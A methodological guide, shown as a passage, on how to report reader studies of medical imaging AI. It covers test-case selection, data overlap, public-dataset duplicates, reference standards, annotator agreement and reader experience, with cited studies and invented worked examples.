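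Joining the points with straight lines, as in the chest X-ray example, gives the unaided radiologists an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. In *Esophageal cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, another study of the same task, three radiologists had unaided AUCs of 0.855, 0.820 and 0.930, which rose to 0.910, 0.955 and 0.965 with AI. The two studies calculated AUC differently, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of cases is the most obvious reason the unaided AUCs differ so much.

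Some of the gain may also have come from the instructions. The boxes showed the radiologists which organ to look at, and a simple reminder to check the oesophagus might have helped too. The specificity figures are hard to interpret because the correct negatives and false alarms add up to 72 for the software and 60 for the unaided radiologists, although only 48 patients were free of cancer. Sui and colleagues seem to have counted places in the oesophagus, not patients, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many people would have an unnecessary endoscopy.

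Sui and colleagues disclose their selection clearly and list it among the study's limitations. Other investigators have built test sets the same way. Ridley (2020), in *AI improves lung cancer detection on x-rays*, reported on a South Korean study of lung cancers that radiologists had initially missed on chest X-rays. This design is useful for testing whether software can catch what people overlook, as long as nobody quotes the result as the gain for all cancers.

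### Patients compared with the intended population

The FDA recommends that companies report the patients' age, sex, race and relevant medical history, and compare these patients with the people clinicians will use the software on. Most of this fits in a single table, and CLAIM's item 36 covers a similar table.

Sui and colleagues' table shows how useful these details are to a reviewer. In the test set, patients with cancer had a mean age of 51, and those without had a mean age of 42. The missed tumours had a mean size of 0.87 cm, compared with 1.27 cm for the tumours used in training. The table also contains a mistake, since the stages listed for the 52 cancers add up to only 47. There is no comparison with everyone who had a chest CT at the hospital, where the software would be used.

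If a paper omits patient details, the safest assumption is that its result applies only to people like those who attend the source hospital. Even that can be too broad for some groups. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a 2025 review of public datasets, warns of a growing age bias in medical AI. A study that doesn't report its patients' ages may well have included no children.

Companies that rely on images from abroad should also explain to the FDA why the data reflect patients and medical practice in the United States. A journal paper could include a similar explanation for the country where the software is meant to be used.

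### Patient overlap between training and test data

Software does better on patients whose images were in its training data. Suppose a test set has 100 cancers, 20 of which were also in the training data. The software marks 19 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80, so its measured sensitivity is 75%, although it would be only 70% for new patients. In a reader study, this overlap inflates the readers' aided score but not their unaided score, so it inflates the measured gain by the same amount.

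CLAIM's item 19 covers how investigators divided the data into training and test sets, and item 20 covers the level at which they kept the sets apart. Investigators should separate the sets by patient, because otherwise scans from one person could end up in both.

When a paper doesn't address overlap between training and test patients, the scan dates are often the only clue. Sui and colleagues took their training scans from February 2017 to April 2019 and their test scans from January 2017 to December 2019, all from one hospital. They do not report checking whether any patient was in both sets. If radiologists missed a patient's cancer on one scan, that patient may have had another scan before surgery and so could have qualified for both. There is no evidence that this happened, but one sentence in the paper could have stated whether it did.

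Even an explicit statement may not establish that a study's cases were separate from the training data. The breast ultrasound study reports choosing cases from 2015 to 2020 to separate them in time from training data acquired through 2019. Those periods overlap for five years, so the dates can't show whether the two sets contain different patients.

Authors who test a commercial product may not know what data the company trained it on. They should ask the company, and say so in the paper if it won't answer.

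### Earlier use of the same test set

Repeated testing on the same cases can inflate a program's score even when none of the patients are in the training data. Suppose developers test ten versions of their software on the same 100 cancers, and each version would find 70% of cancers in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average by luck alone. Versions of the same program tend to miss the same cancers, so the real effect is usually smaller, but readers cannot detect it if a paper reports only the best-scoring version.

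The FDA recognises that test cases are hard to acquire, and its advice depends on what has changed since the last test. If the company has changed only the style of the marks, new readers who don't know the earlier results may be enough. If it has retrained the software, or the software is new, the FDA encourages the use of newly acquired cases. A company that still wants to reuse cases should:

- draw them at random from a larger database that grows over time;
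- retire images from outdated equipment or protocols;
- set a small, fixed limit on how many times it uses each case;
- keep the developers away from the images and from all but summary results;
- log every use, with the names of the people involved, the test conditions and the summary results;
- recruit new readers for each study.

The company should also report results separately for the cases it has used before and the cases it hasn't. If the software does much better on the old cases, it has probably become tuned to them, although each group will be small and its confidence interval wide. The log should cover tests that the company never reported to the agency.

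CLAIM has no item on earlier use of the test set, so a journal paper may not mention it. A reviewer can look for previous papers from the same group that report the same hospital, dates and number of cases. If the cases come from a public dataset, a reviewer can reasonably assume that someone has used them before.

### Public datasets

Some reader studies use shared data. In Zhao and colleagues' review, one study took some of its chest X-rays from the Lung Image Database Consortium, a public collection in the United States, and another used X-rays from a large screening trial. Public data can cause problems because the same scan can appear in several datasets under different names.

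Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched 1,034 public datasets with about 565,000 three-dimensional scans for duplicates. They used perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that is similar for near-identical images. They found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates involving 65,000 images, more than one in ten. There are more pairs than images because four copies of one scan make six pairs. The true number is higher because hashing misses some copies.

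Duplicates spread because researchers build new datasets out of old ones. LiTS, a set of liver scans, overlaps with part of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG both include the LiTS scans. AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those datasets, so the same liver scan can enter it by two routes. Similarly, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both contain AutoPET. A team that trained software on one and tested it on the other might call this external testing, although some of the patients would be the same.

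The original hospitals can be hard to trace as well. Kirchhoff and colleagues rate the record of origins as limited for 10 of the 12 other collections they list, and for two of these the list of sources is unpublished. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* describes most public ultrasound datasets as coming from a single centre and a single manufacturer, with little information on the devices or patients. Even a dataset with perfect labels is a poor test if nobody knows whose scans it contains.

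Authors who take cases from a public dataset should give its name and version, list the cases they used, and trace them to their original source. Kirchhoff and colleagues have put their codes online so that others can check for overlap. A match is strong evidence of a problem, but finding no match does not prove that the cases are new.

### STANDING Together and the state of dataset documentation

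The fullest advice on describing a dataset comes from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Several of the 18 items deal with the gaps described above. Item 1.1d covers the setting in which the data were originally collected, such as routine care at a particular hospital or a clinical trial. Item 1.1e covers how the creators sampled the data and merged data from several sources. Reporting those details would expose a chain like the one from LiTS to AbdomenAtlas. Item 1.2a covers which groups of patients are present and which are missing, and items 1.3a to 1.3f cover known limitations, including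 missing data and possible bias in the labels.

For a reader study, the STANDING Together recommendations on dataset use matter most. Under item 2.1a, every dataset should come with documentation that meets the first 18 recommendations, and authors should explain any gaps. Under item 2.2b, they should justify the data as suitable for the intended patients and report any groups with too few cases. Alderman and colleagues want people to treat missing information as a limitation in its own right. They intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist, so a reviewer learns very little from a statement that a study followed STANDING Together unless the paper also answers those questions.

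Dataset creators rarely use the templates that could hold this information. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, looked for uses of five templates, including the Datasheet, a list of questions about a dataset. They found 260 completed documents, but only 18 uses for health data. The Healthsheet matched the STANDING Together recommendations best, covering 29 of the 51 pieces of information they ask for. Thirteen of the 51, including any bias that the labelling process might introduce, are missing from all five templates.

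A dataset can be well described without a template, however, and other audits have examined the descriptions themselves. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* scored 28 datasets of cervical cell images on how well their creators reported 16 details of sample preparation, scanning and labelling. The average score was 11.4, but SIPaKMeD, one of the most widely used datasets, scored only 8, and the lowest scored 2.

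*VIDS* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for four well-known radiology datasets, including the Lung Image Database Consortium's. On average, they met 29% of the requirements in a new standard that the paper proposes, and only 8% of those on provenance, which cover the origin of each label. The datasets' creators could not have followed the new standard, so the scores mainly show how much information is missing for anyone who wants to use the datasets now.

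Researchers who use a public dataset in a reader study can search its original papers for missing details and list what they could not find. They could also publish a description of their own test set. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* provides such a description for an eye-scan dataset, and notes that many similar datasets leave out patients' age, sex and ethnicity, and which eye each scan shows.

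## Reporting how the correct answers were decided

Readers' scores depend on how the investigators decided which cases had the disease. The FDA recommends that companies describe their method and explain why they chose it. The methods it lists include biopsy, follow-up, clinicians' judgement and the output of another device. Many public datasets use another method, in which software extracts labels from old radiology reports.

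| Source of the reference standard | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Pathology | It covers only patients whom someone thought worth a biopsy |
| Follow-up | A short period misses slow-growing disease, and a long one counts disease that began after the scan |
| Another test, such as CT for a chest X-ray | It counts disease that does not show on the images the readers see |
| Expert panel | Its members may overlook the same things as the readers, and another panel might decide differently |
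| Labels from reports | Reports leave findings out, and software misreads some of the rest |

### Pathology, follow-up and second tests

A biopsy is the most direct evidence of disease, but clinicians usually take tissue only from patients they already suspect have it. Investigators therefore often use pathology for the diseased cases and follow-up for the rest. Authors who combine methods should report how many cases they labeled with each, because cases without a biopsy are the most likely to be mislabeled.

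The length of follow-up can favour one side of a comparison. If radiologists spot a cancer on a mammogram, the woman has a biopsy within weeks and the reference standard records a cancer. If only the AI marks the cancer, it may not be found until the next screening round. If follow-up has ended by then, the AI's correct mark counts as a false alarm. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared radiologists and AI after 12, 24, 36 and 48 months of follow-up to look for a period that favoured neither side. A paper that reports only "cancer-free on follow-up" omits the length of follow-up, which is needed to judge whether the comparison was fair.

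A more sensitive test can serve as the reference standard for a less sensitive one. Investigators often use CT this way for chest X-rays, and it can change the results considerably. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites work by Kim and colleagues, who scored one algorithm against two reference standards. Its sensitivity was 69.6% when CT helped to set the labels and 82.7% when a panel set them from the X-rays alone. The lower figure is closer to the share of disease that the algorithm finds, while the higher one is closer to how often it agrees with people reading the same X-rays.

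*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, describes a wider gap between two studies of one family of products. In a study of 60 teeth, an expert and a trainee set the reference standard from the same X-rays the software analysed, and its sensitivity was 92.3%. In a study of 339 teeth, two specialists set the standard from three-dimensional scans, and the software's sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

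Scoring readers on disease that no X-ray could show seems unfair, so some investigators check whether each abnormality is visible on the X-ray. For *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, local teams used CT to find each abnormality, then judged whether it was reasonably identifiable on the matching X-ray. This introduces hindsight bias, because a faint nodule is much easier to see once the CT has shown where it is. Authors who do this should report how many abnormalities they classed as visible and how many as invisible, and give results with and without the invisible ones.

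### Expert panels and independence

Neither the readers nor the AI should help to set the reference standard. In veterinary medicine, a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study in which the AI's output counted towards the majority opinion on each finding, so the AI was judged partly against its own output.

This problem can be less obvious in studies of human patients. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, reviewed 32 studies of software for detecting and measuring bleeding in the brain. In one of them, Kau and colleagues compared the AI with a resident, whose agreement with the reference standard was 0.93 on the kappa scale, where 1 is the maximum. According to the reviewers' table, a resident and a neuroradiologist set that standard. If it was the same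 resident, the high agreement is very weak evidence of the resident's accuracy.

Savage and colleagues used a more careful procedure on 9,954 head scans. Where the AI and the radiologist's report agreed, they accepted the shared answer. Neuroradiologists who had seen neither answer then reviewed the 447 scans on which the two disagreed, plus a random 10% of the others. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a haemorrhage, the reviewers could find it only if the scan was in that 10%. The study compared radiologists working with and without AI, and shared mistakes are more likely when the radiologist has seen the software's answer.

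Reviewing only some of the AI's negative cases can distort sensitivity much more. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* tested a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans. Radiologists reviewed all 93 scans the program flagged and a random 107 of the 4,949 it did not. To calculate results for the whole set, the investigators assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct.

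A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that assumption. Suppose 80 of the 93 flagged scans had clots, and so did one of the 107 sampled negatives. Counting only that one miss gives a sensitivity of 80 out of 81, or 99%. But if one in 107 of all unflagged scans had a clot, the program missed about 46, and its sensitivity was 80 out of 126, or 63%. Papers should therefore report the number of unreviewed cases next to the sensitivity.

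### Labels extracted from reports

Radiology reports are a convenient source of labels because hospitals already have them. But radiologists write them to answer a clinical question and often don't list what is absent. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sets of labels for the same 650 chest X-rays. Two annotators who looked at the images recorded fluid around the lung in 122 and 114 cases, and agreed on 136 cases in their final labels. Two others, who worked from the reports, recorded it in 92 and 93. They gave no label for 455 and 431 cases, presumably because the reports didn't mention fluid. Counting these unlabeled cases as negative would mark some of the 136 patients as having no fluid.

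Software can also misread what a report does contain. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), researchers used a language model to recheck the labels of CT-RATE, a large public set of chest CT scans. They found labels that did not match the reports and identified enlarged lymph nodes as a priority for expert review. They also warn that labels made by a language model can themselves introduce bias. Their check compared labels with reports, so it could not catch anything the original radiologist had missed.

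Having radiologists check the extracted labels helps, but the result depends on how they check them. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 chest radiologists from four countries reviewed labels that a language model had extracted. Three of them judged each case without knowing the others' answers, which is a strong design, but they saw the suggested labels alongside the X-ray and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" when the labels were plausible. People usually accept more suggestions than they would have come up with themselves, so the final labels probably lean towards the model's.

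*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that dataset creators name the software used to extract labels from radiology reports and state its version, its rules and how it treats uncertain wording. Investigators who use these labels in a reader study should include the same details in their paper. If they can't find them, a panel should relabel the test cases.

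### When the AI and the reference standard miss the same cases

Label errors do the most harm when the AI makes the same ones. Suppose a study has 200 diseased cases, and the reference standard misses 20 of them but makes no other mistakes, so it labels 180 cases as diseased. The AI finds 160 of the 200, none of them among the 20 that the reference standard missed. A reader also finds 160, including 16 of those 20. Both have a true sensitivity of 80%, but measured against the reference standard, the AI's sensitivity is 89% (160 of 180) and the reader's is 80% (144 of 180).

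The investigators can calculate sensitivity only from the 180 cases they believe are diseased. These include all 160 diseased cases that the AI found, so its measured sensitivity is 88.9%. They include only 144 of the 160 that the reader found, so the reader's measured sensitivity is 80%, and the investigators count the other 16 correct calls as false alarms. Suppose the AI and the reader each also raise 80 false alarms among the 800 healthy cases.

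| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True specificity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 88.9% | 90% | 90.2% |
| Reader unaided | 80% | 80% | 90% | 88.3% |
| Reader who drops the 16 because the AI did not mark them | 72% | 80% | 90% | 90.2% |

The last row matters most for a reader study. The reader misses 16 more patients by trusting the AI, but the paper would report that the software reduced false alarms without lowering sensitivity.

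The unaided reader's measured sensitivity is correct because the reader's misses are unrelated to the reference standard's errors. The reader finds 80% of the 20 mislabelled cases and 80% of the other 180. The AI's measured sensitivity is too high because the AI misses exactly the cases that the standard mislabels.

Labelling healthy cases as diseased usually lowers the measured sensitivity. If the standard had instead found all 200 diseased cases but also labelled 20 healthy ones as diseased, the reader would probably call about 2 of those 20 positive. The measured sensitivity would then be 162 out of 220, or 73.6%.

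The AI and the reference standard are most likely to share errors when the training and test labels come from the same source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* warns that deep learning models are prone to learn a dataset's errors as well as its medical content. Authors should therefore state whether the same people or the same software labelled both sets. It also helps if a separate panel reviews a sample of the cases on which the AI and the reference standard agree, since reviewing only the disagreements cannot uncover findings that both missed.

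### What to disclose about the annotators

CLAIM and STARD-AI cover much of what a paper should report about the people who set the reference standard, and the FDA adds several details. A complete account gives:

- the number of annotators, and how many of them labelled each case;
- their specialty, qualifications and years of experience;
- their instructions and training, including any criteria such as the smallest nodule that counted;
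- what they could see, such as earlier reports, later scans, clinical notes or the AI's output;
- whether any of them also served as a reader or helped to develop the AI;
- how the investigators combined their answers;
- how well the annotators agreed before any discussion;
- the number of indeterminate cases, and what the analysis did with them.

The information annotators saw affects how hard the test is for readers. Weissflog and colleagues list two studies of the same haemorrhage software. In one, a consultant with more than 15 years' experience had full access to the clinical and radiological data, while in the other, the experts could not see follow-up scans or most of the clinical information. Annotators with more information will catch more disease, so readers who see only the images will appear to miss more.

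The rule for combining annotators' answers can matter even more. Suppose three annotators independently label the same 1,000 cases, and each catches 80% of the 200 diseased cases and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 healthy ones.

| A case counts as diseased if | Diseased cases labelled diseased | Healthy cases labelled diseased | Total labelled diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator flags it | 198 | 114 | 312 |
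| At least two flag it | 179 | 6 | 185 |
| All three flag it | 102 | 0 | 102 |

The same three people would produce a reference standard with 312 diseased cases under one rule for combining their labels and 102 under another. Real annotators tend to hesitate over the same images, so the totals would usually be closer, but a paper that mentions only "consensus of three radiologists" does not tell readers which rule was used. Consensus can also mean a discussion, in which the most senior person may prevail. Discussions are hard to replicate, so papers should report how many cases were discussed and how many labels changed.

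*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* describes its panel well. Two radiologists with more than eight years' experience, who had not taken part in the initial readings, independently reviewed all 229 CT scans. They saw neither the AI's output nor the first readers' reports. They resolved disagreements by consensus or, failing that, consulted a third person. The paper does not report how often the two disagreed.

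### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement is easy to misread because people often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among three or more. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, had three reviewers independently decide whether 214 papers belonged in their review. Observed agreement was 0.933 and chance agreement was 0.455, so kappa was (0.933 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 0.877.

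When disease is rare, two people who mostly answer "no" will agree on most cases by chance alone. Pettet and colleagues, in a study included in Weissflog and colleagues' review, compared AI with a radiologist on 1,315 head scans. The radiologist found bleeding on 112 and the AI flagged 165, including 96 of the radiologist's 112. They agreed on 93.5% of the scans, but two people giving positive answers at random at those rates would agree on about 81%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.66.

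Pettet and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, and got 0.92. Agreement on the same scans was therefore 93.5%, 0.66 or 0.92, depending on the measure. Authors who publish only one measure can choose the most flattering, so papers should also report the counts used to calculate it.

Leaving out difficult cases also raises kappa. When Mai and colleagues dropped the 21 papers on which at least one reviewer had answered "unsure", their kappa rose from 0.877 to 0.943. They treat the lower figure as the real one. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement on every case, before the annotators discuss any.

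A good account for the study of ten radiologists and 200 chest CT scans might read as follows. Three chest radiologists with 9, 14 and 21 years' experience, none of whom was a reader or had worked on the software, independently decided whether each scan showed a nodule of at least 6 mm. They saw the scan and any later CT, but not the original report or the software's marks. All three agreed on 171 scans (kappa 0.81), about half of which had a nodule. They settled 25 of the other 29 by discussion. The main analysis leaves out the four they could not settle, and a second analysis counts those four first as diseased and then as disease-free.

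### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of answers

Four indeterminate scans out of 200 would hardly affect a result, but in some fields the share is far larger. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), an expert panel graded 50 knee X-rays and placed 23 in the uncertain middle of the scale.

The study tested 51 Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. Each judged the 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, once with AI and once without, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, students gave an initial answer, saw the software's prediction, its confidence and a coloured map of the areas the prediction was based on, and then gave a final answer. The study enrolled 68 students, but 17 missed the second session.

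The images came from a public collection whose labels use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The investigators excluded images labelled grade 1, which means doubtful. By the public labels, 25 knees were healthy and 25 had osteoarthritis. The developers had trained the AI on other images from the same source. The investigators chose the 50 images so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of them, to study how people respond to imperfect advice.

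When the public labels, the AI and the students disagreed systematically on some images, the investigators asked a radiologist and two residents to grade all 50 again. The three graded independently, without knowing the public labels, the AI's predictions or the students' answers, and then met to resolve their differences. Of the 25 knees with a healthy public label, the panel graded 14 as doubtful and 5 as diseased. Of the 25 with a diseased label, it graded 9 as doubtful and none as healthy. That left 27 clear cases, 21 diseased and 6 healthy.

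The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it (p = 0.002) when scored against the public labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% (p = 0.178) when scored against the panel on the 27 clear images. Baltay and colleagues also scored the same decisions in several other ways. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means students were more likely to be right with AI.

| Labels used | Images scored | Odds ratio | p |
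|---|---|---|---|
| Public | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Public | The 27 clear images | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public | The 23 indeterminate images | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Panel | The 27 clear images | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

Most of the gain was on the 23 images that the panel could not classify. Judged by the public labels, after seeing the AI's answer, students changed 116 decisions on those images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. On the 27 clear images, the figures were 68 and 33. The AI's measured benefit was therefore largest where it steered students towards labels that the panel would not endorse.

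The odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16 are close, and the second comes from about half as many decisions, which makes a significant result harder to reach. They therefore don't show that the benefit was real under one set of labels and absent under the other. A separate test comparing each student's two scores found a small gain on the clear images (p = 0.037). On those images, the public labels and the panel's gave nearly the same odds ratio, so dropping the 23 images did more than relabelling to shrink the effect. The rows that keep all 50 images are better evidence that the labels matter.

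The accuracy figures on the clear images also look better than they are. Someone who called every knee diseased would be right on 21 of the 27, or 77.8%, almost the same accuracy as the students had without AI.

Baltay and colleagues are careful about what their panel can prove. The panel's kappa was 0.181 on the five-grade scale, which is slight agreement, and 0.381 when the grades were reduced to diseased or not. The three annotators were within one grade of each other 84% of the time, so they mostly disagreed about borderline knees. Their average grade was 1.43, against 1.22 for the public labels, and they may simply have been stricter. Some images with identical individual grades received different final grades after discussion. The study supports only the claim that the conclusion changed with the choice between two expert standards, and it did not show that either standard was truer.

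The data also did not show that the AI and the public labels shared errors, as they do in the example with 1,000 cases. The investigators had set the number of AI mistakes in advance, at eight missed diagnoses and seven false alarms, so the sample cannot show how the AI normally errs. The AI matched the public label on 17 (61%) of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 (82%) of the other 22. If the AI had copied the labels' mistakes, the first percentage should not have been lower.

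The handling of indeterminate cases also changed what kind of mistake students seemed to make, so a hospital worried about overtrust in software could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers. Baltay and colleagues counted the times students agreed with the AI when it was wrong. With the 23 indeterminate images left out, all of these errors were missed diagnoses. With the 23 counted as healthy, 247 of 354 errors were false alarms. With the 23 counted as diseased, all 533 were missed diagnoses.

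The students were not clinicians, the AI was deliberately mediocre, and the investigators did not check whether any patient's images appeared in both the training and the test data. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about radiologists. But the scoring problem doesn't depend on who the readers are, and it also affects studies of clinicians that use public labels. Baltay and colleagues recommend that papers report how the investigators built the reference standard, how well the annotators agreed, the direction of the errors and how the analysis treated ambiguous cases.

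### How often the reference standard is missing or vague

Many papers do not even name their reference standard. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of software that reconstructs brain MRI images from faster, less complete scans, and could not identify a reference standard in 109 (41.4%). Of these, 47 stated none, and 62 mentioned a "ground truth" without explaining what it was.

That figure may not hold for reader studies. In MRI reconstruction, the reference standard is often a slower, complete scan instead of a diagnosis, and only 57 of the 263 studies involved human readers. Mai and colleagues also had no second person check the data they extracted from the papers.

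In the 57 studies with readers, the reference standard was judged to be at low risk of bias in 26, at high risk in 16 and unclear in 15. A common reason for a high-risk rating was incorporation bias, where the images being compared had also been used to define which lesions were real.

Weissflog and colleagues found a similar mixture in studies of commercial software for brain haemorrhage. Neither Kundisch and colleagues nor Zia and colleagues reported the experience of the people who set the standard. Voter and colleagues relied on a single neuroradiologist's report for each scan and did not describe any quality checks. Chien and colleagues reported 99.16% accuracy, but the reviewers' table lists no reference standard for their study.

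Reporting was even weaker for software that measures the volume of a bleed. None of the studies reported a formal check on the quality of the annotators' outlines. In one study, by Odland and colleagues, a trained student traced the bleeds with semi-automatic software and a neurosurgeon reviewed the tracings, but the investigators did not test whether either would draw the same outline twice. Without that test, a 5 mL difference between the AI and the reference standard could be the AI's error or the student's.

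Some recent detection studies report more fully how they decided the correct answers. Kang and colleagues had two neurologists with 6 to 10 years' experience label every Korean scan independently, and a third with 11 years' experience reviewed disagreements, which were settled by majority vote. This takes one sentence to report, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit it.

### CLEARR-AI

Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*, offer a framework for describing how people labelled a set of medical images. They call it CLEARR-AI and adapted it from an 11-step workflow for pathology. It has seven components:

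1. Objectives: what the labelled data are for, and which patients they represent.
2. Data dictionary: definitions of every label, with instructions, examples and training materials.
3. Study design: how many annotators label each case, in what order, and how experts resolve differences.
4. Annotation methods: the software or equipment, including any AI that assisted the annotators.
5. Image curation: how the investigators sampled the images and any regions within them.
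6. Annotators: how the investigators recruited them, their qualifications and their relationship to the developer.
7. Quality review: what the investigators checked, what they changed during the project and why.

Elfer and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, applied the framework to their own pilot study and found several shortcomings. In the study, 27 annotators estimated the density of immune cells in 640 regions of breast cancer slides. Thirteen were pathologists, 4 were residents and 10 were listed as "unknown" because they had not completed the registration survey. Nobody had checked whether the annotators finished their training. Some regions received more annotations than others, and the slides had no accompanying patient information.

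For the main study, which began in June 2023, the team required annotators to pass a course and a proficiency test, controlled who labelled which batch, and collected patients' age, race and cancer stage. The exercise exposed gaps while the team could still fix them, which is a good reason to complete such a form after a pilot instead of when writing the paper.

The evidence for the CLEARR-AI framework is limited. Elfer and colleagues developed it without a formal consensus process like those behind STARD and CLAIM, and tested it on one project in one field, run by people who already knew a great deal about annotation. Its seven components don't explicitly include an agreement statistic or a rule for indeterminate cases. Researchers can use CLEARR-AI to plan and describe the labelling in a reader study, but they will need to add both, along with the number of cases on which the annotators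 initially disagreed.

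## Reporting who the readers were and how they were trained

A hospital can expect a gain similar to the one measured in a reader study only if its own clinicians resemble the study's readers, so a paper needs to describe its readers at least as fully as its annotators. DECIDE-AI's items on users cover much of this information, but the forms that usually accompany a reader study do not.

### What to disclose

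| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Number of readers and how the investigators recruited them | Volunteers from the investigators' own department may be unusually keen on AI |
| Specialty and subspecialty | A general radiologist may have far more to gain than a specialist in that organ |
| Years since qualification | One average may cover both trainees and consultants |
| How many of these examinations each reader interprets in a year | A long career may include very few of them |
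| Earlier use of AI, and of this product | Practised users may already know the software's usual mistakes |
| Employer, payment and ties to the vendor | Readers can see when the AI is switched on, and some may want it to do well |
| Training in the software, the rating scale and the task | Part of the gain may come from practice |
| Readers who dropped out, and why | Those who left may be the ones the software helped least |

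Papers can easily omit dropouts, even though they can change the result a lot. Suppose 12 readers start a study. The software raises the sensitivity of eight of them by 6 points and lowers that of the other four by 3 points, so the average gain is 3 points. If three of those four leave before the second session, the average gain among the remaining nine is 5 points. A paper can alert people to this in one sentence that gives the number of readers who started, the number who finished and the reasons for leaving.

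### Years of experience

A hospital learns almost nothing from a paper that describes its readers only as "experienced". Giving their years of experience is better, but it leaves out how often they do the task. Here are ten invented readers for the study of 200 chest CT scans.

| Reader | Specialty | Years since qualifying | Chest CTs a year | Has used nodule software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chest | 4 | 3,000 | Yes |
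| B | Chest | 7 | 2,600 | Yes |
| C | Chest | 11 | 2,400 | No |
| D | General | 2 | 300 | No |
| E | General | 3 | 500 | No |
| F | General | 6 | 600 | No |
| G | General | 9 | 400 | Yes |
| H | General | 14 | 350 | No |
| I | General | 16 | 200 | No |
| J | General | 21 | 150 | No |

A paper could truthfully describe these readers as "ten radiologists with a median of eight years' experience". But if their yearly volumes have been constant, reader A has interpreted 12,000 chest CTs in 4 years and reader J 3,150 in 21. The two most senior readers also interpret the fewest chest CTs each year. A table like this takes little space, and authors can put it in a supplement if the journal objects.

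The type of experience matters as well as its length. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of experience for each of its nine readers. One reader had 9 years in radiology, 4 in neuroradiology and 3 in neuroradiology procedures. If the paper had given only one figure for this reader, it could have been any of the three.

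### Clashing definitions

Many papers group their readers as junior or senior but define these groups differently. The table shows how several studies and reviews would class a radiologist with five years' experience. The first five rows are studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues.

| Study or review | Class at five years |
|---|---|
| CT of salivary gland tumours | Junior |
| Prostate MRI, Li and colleagues | Junior |
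| Prostate MRI, Mehralivand and colleagues | High experience (more than 3 years) |
| CT of lung nodules, Wataya and colleagues | Middle group (3 to 5 years) |
| CT of lung nodules, Hsu and colleagues | Senior |
| Zhao and colleagues' own grouping | Medium (5 to 9 years) |

The two prostate studies used the same kind of scan, but the same reader would be a junior in one and among the most experienced in the other. For a study of ovarian tumours by Wang and colleagues, the review's table lists a "junior" radiologist with 13 years' experience. The label may be a copying mistake, because some of that study's readers appear twice in the table.

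Inconsistent definitions of junior and senior readers also make pooled results hard to interpret. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled three studies of lung nodules on CT and found that AI raised junior readers' sensitivity by 17.4 percentage points. One of the three studies contributed readers with one and five years' experience, and another reported only a combined average for readers with two, six and eight years. The 11-point gain for senior readers came from a single study in which the least experienced senior also had five years. Singh and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that juniors benefit more.

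Papers should report each reader's years of experience next to that reader's results, so that others can regroup readers by experience. Nineteen of the 34 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review gave individual years, but the reviewers could use only 13 studies to compare experience levels. Some of the others didn't match the years to the individual results.

### Training in the software, the scale and the task

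The FDA recommends training readers to use the software and take part in the study, with a representative mix of normal and abnormal practice cases. It also recommends training them to use the rating scale, especially if clinicians don't normally use one, to avoid results that nobody can interpret.

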